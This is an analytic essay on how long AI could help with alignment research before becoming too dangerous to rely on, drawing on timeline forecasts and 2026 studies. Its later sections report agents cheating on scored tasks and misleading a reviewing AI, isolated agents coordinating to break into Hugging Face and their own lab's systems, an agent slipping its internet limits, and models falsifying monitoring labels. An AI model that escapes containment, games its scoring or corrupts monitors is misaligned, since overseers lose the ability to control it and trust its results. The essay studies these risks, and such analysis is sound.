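Plan C leaves much more to a single company. *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a draft supplement to *AI 2040* about what a responsible leading company should work on in a Plan C scenario. Such a company can slow down only as far as its lead allows. Cotra expected the leading companies to be within about a month of each other. If AI sped up alignment research as much as Greenblatt expects it to speed up algorithmic research, a one-month delay would add six to eight months of work at the human pace. Karnofsky's imaginary company, with a lead of six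 months to two years, could add three to sixteen years of work at that pace.

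## Forecasts of slower progress

Greenblatt expects AI to take over AI research completely around 2030 or 2031. FutureSearch's median forecast for the superhuman coder alone was 2033. Some forecasters expect people to keep using AI as a manageable tool for decades. They think that the last research tasks will resist automation, that organisations adopt new technology slowly, or that AI helps AI research too little for progress to become self-reinforcing. If they are right, the period when AI can help with alignment research before becoming too dangerous to rely on could last much longer, or it could simply start later.

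### A model in which AI never does everything

In February 2026, Thomas Kwa spent about 15 hours writing METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. He simplified the AI Futures Project's model from 33 parameters to eight because he thought it depended too much on METR's time horizon trend. In the original model, changing the one parameter that sets how sharply this trend bends upwards could move the forecast date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

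Kwa's model instead tracks f, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. As in Davidson's 2023 model, people move to the remaining tasks, each of which gets 1/(1 − f) times as much human effort. The efficiency of software, S, improves at the rate

dS/dt = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

where L is the human workforce and C is the supply of chips. The exponents α and ζ set how much each of these helps, and β sets how quickly new improvements get harder to find. As effective compute (C × S) grows, f rises along an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% but never reaches it. Kwa describes his inputs as basically educated guesses:

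| Input | Value or range |
|---|---|
| Growth in software efficiency in January 2026 | 5 times a year |
| Share of AI research tasks automated in January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
| Growth in effective compute that takes automation from 50% to 73% | About 4.5 to 67 times |
| Labour's share of the combined exponent, α/(α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Combined exponent, α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| Difficulty of further improvement, β | 0.3 to 1 |
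| Human workforce | Doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| Chips | Grow 2.6 times a year until 2029, then more slowly |

Kwa's median date for 99% automation is 2032 (he gives both mid-2032 and the end of 2032). A rough calculation from the midpoints of his ranges gives late 2031. Going from 37.5% to 99% automation requires about two million times as much effective compute, which takes a little under six years if effective compute grows 13-fold a year (5 × 2.6).

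Kwa makes three deliberately conservative assumptions: AI never automates all of the research, its progress doesn't become superexponential, and extra work on one task can't make up for a shortage of work on another. In most of his simulations, AI companies still produce 300 to 3,000 times as much research by 2035. He thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. His own model gives a later date only if automation is slow and finding improvements also gets harder very quickly.

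The model doesn't cover takeoff, because Kwa treats choosing experiments and writing code as a single skill. He warns that if superhuman research taste made AI development orders of magnitude more efficient, takeoff could be faster than his model suggests. So his smooth curves aren't evidence that progress would stay smooth after 2032.

If the alignment window opens when AI can do half of AI research, the midpoint forecasts are that it opens in 2026 and that 99% automation comes about five years later. AI would speed up research only modestly in that time, because progress depends much less on labour than on chips. Even 99% automation would make research just 2.6 times as fast as with no automation. If alignment research sped up as much, the five years would yield about nine years of work at the human pace. That is only slightly more than Greenblatt's figures imply for the single year after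 full automation, but people would have five years to check the work. The model doesn't specify what would close the window, so the five years cover only the period of partial automation, and the AI might become untrustworthy before or after that period ends.

### The expert panel's median of 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates for a much more demanding milestone. In April and May 2026, the institute surveyed AI experts, superforecasters (people with a record of accurate geopolitical predictions) and members of the public. It defined AGI as a commercially available AI that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The AI also had to cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour.

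The institute asked how likely it was that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such an AI existed, and when they would agree if they did. The median expert gave an 80% probability. Assuming the panel did agree before 2100, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047.

Multiplying the experts' figures gives only a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and a 20% chance by 2039. This conversion is rough because it combines the median answers to two questions. A footnote describes AGI differently, as AI that beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks.

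These dates can't be used as forecasts of when AI will become too dangerous to rely on for alignment research. An AI could be excellent at AI research and hacking but fail to meet the definition because it was mediocre at managing sales, or because its developer hadn't released it. The panel also thought AI could have enormous effects sooner, with experts giving an average 35% chance that by 2040 it would matter at least as much as a "technology of the millennium" such as agriculture.

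The dates are also a poor guide to when the window opens, because AI can run alignment experiments long before it outperforms professionals in every occupation. Someone who thinks the window opens once AI is a useful assistant could accept the panel's date and still expect more than twenty years of help.

The institute's results suggest that its forecasters underestimate the pace of progress. When the survey began, the best AI could do 1.5-hour software tasks with 80% success. The median expert expected the task length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview, so most of the growth that both groups expected by December had already happened.

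The median forecast for when AI would complete eight-hour tasks at the same success rate was 2030 among experts and 2028 among superforecasters. If the horizon doubles every four months, as Kokotajlo assumes, it would grow from three hours to eight in under six months. Forecasters had also underestimated progress in mathematics. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and experts had given 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025).

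These misses are a good reason to move the panel's benchmark forecasts earlier. They are weaker evidence about AGI, because AI could master short tasks with clear answers long before it could do every professional's job.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, question whether there will be a single date when AI becomes too dangerous to use. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people stayed in control.

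Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful products and adopting those products. Even if a model improves quickly, a hospital still has to test a product, train its staff, change its procedures and decide who is liable for mistakes. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because their owners had to redesign the buildings and reorganise the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous, because regulation and caution are strongest there.

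Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish an AI's abilities from the power people give it. A highly capable system can't empty a bank's accounts if it has no access to them. Companies can limit each system's permissions, monitor what it does, and install automatic cut-offs, as engineers do with other hazardous technology. Narayanan and Kapoor expect much of people's future work to be directing and supervising AI. They also think people would trust a system with important decisions only after it had been reliable on minor ones, so bad behaviour should show up while it is still easy to fix.

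On this view, AI already helps alignment researchers and can keep doing so for decades. How far people can rely on it would depend on the job and the safeguards, so it might become too dangerous to use for one job while staying safe for others. Better controls could often make it safe enough for that job again.

Slow adoption matters less inside the companies that build AI. A company can give a new model to its own researchers without waiting for customers or regulators, so an intelligence explosion wouldn't require adoption by hospitals, which may take decades. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* quotes OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months.

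The argument about power also assumes that companies will limit what their AI can access. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents suggests that even a leading developer can fail to set such limits. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that people learn to control a technology through early, survivable failures like this one. That reply depends on failures staying survivable and on the AI not behaving better during testing than in use.

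Later in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a joint article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with several contributors to *AI 2027*. Both groups agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrived, and that strong AGI wouldn't be normal if companies developed and deployed it in the near future. They disagree mainly about how soon that could happen. This agreement is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that change will be gradual with today's systems, but it gives little reason to expect the same of the AI that alignment researchers worry about most.

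### How strong the feedback is

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight other economists, estimates whether progress could go on accelerating if a company stopped adding staff and chips. They measure AI's abilities in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The acceleration sustains itself if

(return to research) × (gain in research effort per point) × (points gained from better algorithms) > 1

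They estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, which makes the return to research about 1. The last number is about 6.5, so one more point takes roughly 15% more effective compute. For better algorithms to supply the next point, each point has to make research at least 15% more productive.

To compare this with what has happened, they start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI helped engineers at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold uplift. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% a point, too little for the acceleration to sustain itself. At 15% a point, the uplift would have been more than ninefold.

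Cunningham and his colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and that research as a whole gains less than engineers do. Both corrections would lower the 9% figure. But they also think each point now helps research more than earlier points did, which the average doesn't show.

The threshold is at least as uncertain as the 9% figure. The paper also cites an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. The paper doesn't put that estimate into the formula, but doing so lowers the threshold to about 7%, and the loop would already sustain itself. But new coding agents may now be making research effort grow much faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold again. Two of the authors, writing for METR (2026), called the calibration "very loose" and said they couldn't rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration".

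Even if feedback crossed the threshold, progress might speed up only temporarily. If two processes each use half of a company's compute and AI nearly eliminates the compute that one of them needs, the company's efficiency only doubles. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that can pick only the low-hanging fruit. On this model, the agents' early successes may reveal little about whether they can make harder improvements. Progress could also speed up only in narrow skills whose results are easy to check, which would do little for conceptual alignment research.

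In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam estimated that the feedback would have to be "roughly 5–10× stronger" to sustain itself, whereas the economists' figures of 9% and 15% imply that it would have to be less than twice as strong.

Naam's most striking evidence is OpenAI's record of how its models do on real research tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded without human help 86% of the time. The task length at which they succeeded 80% of the time was about 15 minutes over the first seven months of 2026, and the figure for July alone was no higher. Benchmark trends suggested about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, and *AI 2027* had predicted about 11 hours for July.

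This is good evidence that AI still can't do research by itself, but it is an unreliable measure of progress. Researchers may give better models harder or vaguer tasks of the same length, and they may step in to save time when the model would eventually have succeeded. If Naam is right, today's AI can help with experiments under close supervision, but the window for using AI is still a long way off if it opens only when AI can do alignment research autonomously. A weak feedback loop would also delay the point when AI becomes too dangerous to rely on, because progress would depend on chips, money and staff, whose growth people can see.

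Diminishing returns are another reason to expect slower progress. According to *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last, and that new ideas are probably getting harder to find.

Naam also argued that AI progress hadn't yet sped up. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a theoretical reason not to rely on this: improvements can start to compound before anyone sees an acceleration. Fast progress doesn't prove that they are compounding either, since research may have become more productive in general.

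Newer evidence weakened Naam's argument. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covered Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones. Their benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR attributed most of the increase to AI. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The near-doubling doesn't establish that progress would keep accelerating without more chips, but it makes a shortfall as large as Naam's harder to believe.

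### Why a late start can still mean a short window

A forecast of AGI in 2050 implies a long window for using AI in alignment research only if that window opens well before 2050. Counting from the AI assistants of 2026, researchers would have 24 years of help. By Carlsmith's stricter standard, the window might not open until around 2050. Its length would then depend on how long takeoff lasts, which could be ten years or six months.

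Kokotajlo suggested that a later takeoff might be faster because companies will have more chips. If the supply grew by only 25% a year, they would have nearly 90 times as many after two decades, and the first AI able to do all of AI research could start with proportionally more copies. Weak feedback from software alone wouldn't rule out a fast takeoff. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI could also speed up chip design and production, and that progress would very likely accelerate eventually if AI improved software, chip design and chip production together. People would probably have more warning of this kind of acceleration, since factories take time to build.

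A late takeoff could also be slow, as Davidson's 2023 model implies. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* adds that growth can run away to infinity only if the time for each feedback loop shrinks rapidly towards zero. That couldn't happen if every new generation of AI needed at least a month of training. But a few monthly generations, each much more capable than the last, could still make AI too dangerous to rely on for alignment research within half a year.

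## What the record to late 2026 shows about the opening and the closing

The events of 2026 can show whether any forecast's opening or closing marker has arrived, but they can't settle how long takeoff would last. By the end of the year, researchers had tried using AI to do alignment research, and AI companies had dealt with agents that broke out of tests and into other organisations' computers.

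### Ten failures that people can already measure

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small open models. The work came out of an Anthropic research programme, and the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8.

| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives way to a user's mistaken belief |
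| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request because someone has disguised it |
| Prompt injection | Obeys an instruction hidden in the data it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or secret steps to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | Says something under pressure that it knows is false |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
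| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, four agents surveyed the published research, and then five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of the five chose a method, wrote it up before seeing any results, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and submitted it for scoring. They could read one another's results and reuse one another's code. The rules forbade copying a stronger model's answers or training on the test questions, and another AI checked their code for violations.

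Each method was scored on how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result it closed. If a model starts at 0.4 and training raises it to 0.7, the method has closed half the gap. Each failure had three to five tests, and the agents had to maximise the geometric mean of the scores across them. With two tests, closing 80% of the gap on one and 20% on the other gives a geometric mean of 40%. A method that makes no progress on even one test scores zero overall.

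The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary. For every failure, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (later retitled without "Reliably") reports in an appendix to its first version that, as a side effect, the models got worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The paper's check for lost abilities missed this because it could only catch drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

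Chen and colleagues also recruited 28 people who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had each written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the human ideas.

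But the humans had a much harder assignment, because they couldn't test an idea and then revise it, which is most of what the agents did. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 noisy scores. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores varied randomly with a standard deviation of three points, the highest score would be about eight points too high. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison, and they accept that researchers at leading AI companies might have had stronger ideas.

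An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, not counting the chips for training. Researchers in the study earned $150 an hour, so eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200.

The agents didn't need a person to choose their direction either. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from the human ideas and let the agents choose for themselves in another 30, and both groups did about equally well. But all the agents had read a survey of published research, and they mostly refined what they found there. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used one published technique. Agents like these could speed up alignment research a lot where someone has already found a promising technique and built a good test, but they might do little elsewhere.

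A monitor caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Mostly they resubmitted an unchanged model hoping for a luckier score, but some imitated the test in their training data or tried to mislead the AI that reviewed their plans. None of the cheating methods won. Even at this rate, though, a search through 150 methods would contain three or four cheats, and a single undetected cheat with the top score would spoil the result. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal plans to cheat in its written reasoning, but it warns that future models might not. OpenAI has found that its own models' reasoning became harder to monitor.

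Another experiment resembled OpenAI's 2023 plan, in which each AI would help align a slightly more capable one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, which scores two points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or about seven weeks of progress at the index's recent pace. Sonnet's best attempt needed only about 2,400 training examples. It closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released.

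Sonnet was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced those scores, and the audit covered only the ten failures. Nobody tested whether the improvement would last through extensive further training on other tasks, which a company would do next with a real model.

An earlier study examined how to train a strong model using only a weaker one's supervision, a problem that mattered a great deal to Aschenbrenner. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (including Leike, formerly of OpenAI) concluded that this kind of research is already practical to automate. Here too, the agents had a numerical score to improve, and on a set of chat data they reached 0.97, where 1 means matching a model trained on correct labels. This took 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000, according to Anthropic.

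### Research questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research without a numerical target. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers that had just been submitted to a leading machine-learning conference. For each question, they gave an agent six days, $3,000 to spend on running the AI, and chips for experiments. The agents again ran on Opus 4.8. The original papers' authors then graded the agents' papers as if they were conference submissions.

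One question was close to alignment research, because it concerned the personas that language models take on and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting when the kind of data a model receives has changed. The original authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring the first 2 out of 6 and the second 1 out of 6. One author called the experiments and choices of method "bizarre, and hard to understand".

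The engineering went well. The agents repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and surveyed the literature well enough to impress the reviewers. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

Their judgement was much worse. One agent planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. Both gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours based on small, weak tests, then presented the negative results as findings. They finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent.

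The agents could send drafts to a second AI that acted as a conference reviewer. It rejected them in all fifteen rounds and raised many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims when they should have started again. This AI reviewer did better than those in Greenblatt's experience, which often accepted a flattering account. But both papers were bad, so the reviewer may simply reject everything, as Kirgis and colleagues point out.

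Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the question in their own way. Kapoor and Narayanan, both on the team, had also argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that change would be slow. But the team published the reviews for others to check, and a second run on one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways. Both companies have released stronger models since then.

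Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, offers a way to reconcile these results. He distinguishes experiments, conceptual research, and the direct work of making a particular model more aligned. He counts test design as closer to conceptual research, because AI could automate the rest of experimental work without automating test design. In Anthropic's study, people had already done this conceptual work when they chose the ten failures and validated the tests. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer and made poor decisions about it.

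The alignment window has therefore opened by the loosest standard but not by the strictest. The first of Carlsmith's two stages, in which AI automates experiments before people trust it with conceptual work, seems to have begun for problems with good tests. Nothing in either study comes close to his "alignment MVP", which would have to match the best human experts at conceptual work as well.

### What the companies say they have reached

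In September 2026 OpenAI said that "according to our measurements" it had an automated research intern, a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, had set that target date the previous autumn, along with March 2028 for AI that can do more advanced research, The Information reported at the time. OpenAI intends the 2028 system to work on alignment as well as deep learning. If it arrives on schedule, it will come eight months after the date by which the company once hoped to have solved alignment with such a system's help.

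OpenAI's research intern falls well short of an automated coder. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that people still decide what needs to be done and give the agents limited pieces of the work. OpenAI's figures on agent work measure only how much work the company hands over, and the article warns against reading them as a count of the researchers that agents could replace.

Anthropic's equivalent measure, an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads", rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, with people still supervising. Anthropic had its own models do the ratings, so people outside the company have little reason to rely on the exact figure, but error is unlikely to explain all of such a steep rise.

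The record is still hard to reconcile with Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027. On the schedule Greenblatt worked out for that prediction, AI would do virtually all research engineering by December 2026. In November, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its planned share sale that none of its current models had crossed its own threshold for sharply accelerated AI-driven progress, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. The company also didn't expect to be able to let Claude build its successors safely without meaningful human oversight.

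Along with its denial, Anthropic warned in the filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #193*). It conceded that it had not always noticed such accelerations immediately and might miss one in future. Cotra's plan for using AI in safety research depends on people seeing the period coming, but Anthropic, one of the companies best placed to see it, says it might not.

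METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled in speed is the closest to an independent measurement. It doesn't establish a lasting doubling, and it covers only capabilities. Neither company has an equivalent figure for alignment research. Chen and colleagues expect alignment to improve more slowly, because the harder failures may appear only after an AI has worked for days, which makes each experiment long and expensive.

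Human review has already become the bottleneck as Claude writes more of Anthropic's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Code is easier to check than a claim that a model is safe.

### Break-ins, a "Critical" rating and a shelved model

Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* pointed out that OpenAI announced the intern a day after acknowledging another incident of misalignment. The incident most relevant to the closing marker happened two months earlier. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, during a test of the agents' hacking ability.

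Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July, and only on 20 July did OpenAI find that its own agents were probably responsible. According to Gear Live (2026), OpenAI also shut down a service it uses for training that day, because agents had compromised the company's research infrastructure. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

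At the end of July, Anthropic also disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported.

In September OpenAI declared GPT-6 Astra its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber risk. It had first treated a model as "High", the level below, in February. The rating measures what Astra can do, not how it tends to behave. In one simulated test, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack decoy targets in 56% of samples while Astra left them alone, according to OpenAI figures in R&D World, so the more dangerous model behaved better. But later in September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

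None of this clearly meets a closing marker, though some of it comes uncomfortably close:

| Closing marker | Who uses it | The position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI can escape, avoid detection and keep running | *AI 2027*, dated January 2027 | Partly met: agents broke into outside systems, and OpenAI took a week to trace the attack to them |
| AI knowingly works against its developer for goals of its own | *AI 2027*, dated September 2027 | Not shown: agents broke rules to do well on tests |
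| Unrecoverable loss of control | Cotra, 0.5% by the end of 2026 | Not met: companies stopped the agents and paused training |
| Superintelligence | OpenAI in 2023, Kokotajlo and Lifland | Not met |

The second row is the hardest to judge. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to understand how the test was scored. This looks like an extreme form of the cheating that Greenblatt complains of, and it doesn't suggest a long-term plan against OpenAI. Still, hundreds of agents cooperated in something the company would have forbidden. In July, Anthropic's researchers published four case studies in which models from several developers misbehaved, for example by sabotaging code and falsifying the labels used to monitor other AI. Case studies can't show how common this behaviour is, and an AI that falsifies monitoring labels damages the tools people would use to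 find out.

### Whether the two ends overlap

Events have happened in somewhat the same order as in *AI 2027*, where an AI that could survive an escape comes before the superhuman coder. AI reached a "Critical" level of hacking ability while the evidence still suggested that it couldn't carry out an open-ended research project. The comparison isn't exact, because Kirgis and colleagues didn't test Astra. But this order would make sense, because companies find it easiest to train skills whose results they can check, and it is usually obvious whether a break-in has worked.

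An AI with a dangerous ability can still do useful research. Astra's skill at hacking doesn't affect whether a training method reduces sycophancy, as long as people can test the method independently. Chen and colleagues hid a test from their agents, used a separate program for scoring, and relied on the operating system to enforce the separation.

OpenAI had also believed that its agents were isolated. They broke out to learn about the scoring, and agents that do alignment research by maximising a safety score have the same incentive to break out. An agent that could reach the hidden test or alter the scores could make a bad method look good, and the company might then use that method to train its next model. So the opening and the closing overlap for particular kinds of work and with particular safeguards. AI with modest hacking skills can already do reliable experiments behind good barriers.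 The same barriers might not contain Astra and its successors, so a company would have to secure its research computers about as well against its own agents as against outside attackers.

Opus 4.8's results make Greenblatt's suggestion of using older models look more practical. It did well on all ten failures, and its cheating was rare and mostly crude. A company could keep using such a model for experimental alignment work after its newest model had become too risky, but people would still have to do the conceptual work.

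### Pauses and "an extra year or two"

The companies paused some of their work after these incidents. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on models headed for release for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, after an agent in training got around the limits on its internet access, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported.

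Pauses of a few weeks add very little alignment work. If AI made alignment research twice as fast, a two-week pause would add four weeks of research at the human pace. OpenAI's September pause also covered tool use, which an AI needs to run experiments. Carlsmith wants to slow down during the sweet spot so that AI can spend longer on safety, but a pause like OpenAI's also stops the most capable models from doing safety work. Such a pause might still be right if the company can't contain those models.

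In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for much more time, "an extra year or two", which would add two to four years of research on the same assumption. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators whatever others did, and OpenAI promised to match that commitment. Mowshowitz reported in *AI #197* that by early December OpenAI had agreed to some form of embedded evaluation and Amodei had published a second essay proposing legislation.

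Evaluators can't slow AI development by themselves, and Anthropic hasn't offered to slow down unless others do too. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's October filing as making the rest of Amodei's plan conditional on the whole industry joining in. He also reads it as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI. In the same filing, Anthropic warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reported. A company can sincerely want an extra year but still be unwilling to fall behind its rivals to get it.

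Extra time also helps only if the people at these companies use it well. Mowshowitz reports in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October and said that AI companies weren't being nearly careful enough. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by early December, one or two months after the date planned for the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

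## Which assumptions make the forecasts differ

The forecasts imply alignment windows of six months to several decades. In the table below, "stated" means the forecaster gave the time between the two markers, usually as the length of takeoff. "Derived" means the length comes from subtracting dates or from adding a marker the forecaster didn't use. The speed-up is how many times faster AI research or AI progress goes, though some forecasters count only algorithmic progress. A blank cell means the forecaster gave no answer. For example, Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* defines both ends of the window by what AI can do but doesn't give a date for either.

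| Forecast | Opening marker | Closing marker | Length | Speed-up | Condition | Stated or derived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2022 | AI safe enough to use | A careless rival can deploy its own AI | Part of a lead of 6 months to 2 years | | A careful company is ahead | Derived |
| Davidson, 2023 | AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks | AI can do all of them, 2043 | 3 years (80% interval 0.3 to 20) | | | Stated |
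| OpenAI, 2023 | Automated alignment researcher | Superintelligence, possibly this decade | | | | |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | AI can do AI research, 2027 | Superintelligence, 2028 | About 1 year | 10 | | Stated |
| Carlsmith, 2025 | AI can radically improve safety | AI could disempower humanity despite precautions | | | | |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | Superhuman coder, March 2027 | Adversarial misalignment, September 2027 | 6 months | 4, rising to 50 | Nobody slows down before then | Derived |
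| Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025 | Superhuman coder, March 2027 | Superintelligence, April 2028 | About 1 year | 5, rising to 2,000 | Training compute stops growing | Stated |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | AI can do all of AI research | 3 years of AI progress later | 60% chance of less than 1 year | Over 3 in those cases | | Derived |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025 | AI tools already in use | | Decades | | People limit what AI can access | Derived |
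| Cotra, 2025 | AI automates AI research | Vastly superhuman AI | About 1 year | | Nobody slows down | Stated |
| Lifland, December 2025 | Automated coder, 2032 | Superintelligence | 60% chance of less than 3 years | | | Stated |
| Kwa, February 2026 | AI can do half of AI research, 2026 | | About 5 years to 99% automation | Up to 2.6 | | Derived |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | | AGI, 2050 | | | The panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists | |
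| *AI 2040*, July 2026 | AI at the level of top experts | Superintelligence, 2040 | Several years | | The US and China agree to slow down | Derived |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Automated coder, first half of 2028 | AI matches top experts, November 2028 | Less than 1 year | | Progress as fast as is feasible | Derived |
| Greenblatt, August 2026 | AI automates AI research, 2030 or 2031 | AI outperforms people at any job, about 2033 | About 1 year | 4 to 5 | | Stated |

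Subtracting one median from another can mislead. The dates in Greenblatt's row are two or three years apart, but he expects the second milestone within about a year of seeing the first.

### Where the window opens and closes

Much of the difference between the forecasts comes from where they start the window. Narayanan and Kapoor count decades from the tools people already use, while Greenblatt counts a year from when AI can do all of AI research. If he also started from the tools of 2026, his window would last about seven years. Davidson's 2023 model gives three years from when AI can do a fifth of cognitive work, but less than one year from when it can do all of it. These are differences of definition, so evidence about AI can't settle them. The studies of 2026 can only show which starting points AI has reached. AI can run alignment experiments that have good tests, but it can't yet do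 open-ended research.

If the window opens when AI can do all of AI research, five of the forecasts nearly agree on its length. Aschenbrenner, Cotra and Greenblatt each expect about a year from then until AI far surpasses people or outperforms them at every job, and Davidson's best guess was less than a year. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median dates are July 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher and April 2028 for superintelligence, nine months later. Their remaining disagreement is mainly about when AI will be able to do all of AI research.

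Their agreement is weaker evidence than five separate estimates would be. Aschenbrenner cites Davidson's work, and Davidson and Cotra were colleagues. Kokotajlo moved his dates after talking to Greenblatt and later relied partly on Greenblatt's impression of how fast coding uplift was growing. Greenblatt built his schedule for Anthropic's prediction by compressing the *AI 2027* schedule. Kwa, who forecasts slower progress, started from the AI Futures Project's model, and several of the forecasts use METR's time horizons. The plans for using the window also overlap. The company in *AI 2027* explicitly follows the plan that Leike and Sutskever published in 2023, so the story isn't independent evidence that other companies would choose that plan.

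The opening date also affects how long the window should be. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that people alone would take four years to get from the superhuman coder to the superhuman researcher, assuming the coder arrives in March 2027. They reason that most obstacles big enough to rule out the researcher in 2027 would have ruled out the coder too. Someone who expects the coder in 2032 can't just move the whole window five years later, because the obstacles that delayed the coder might also lengthen the next step.

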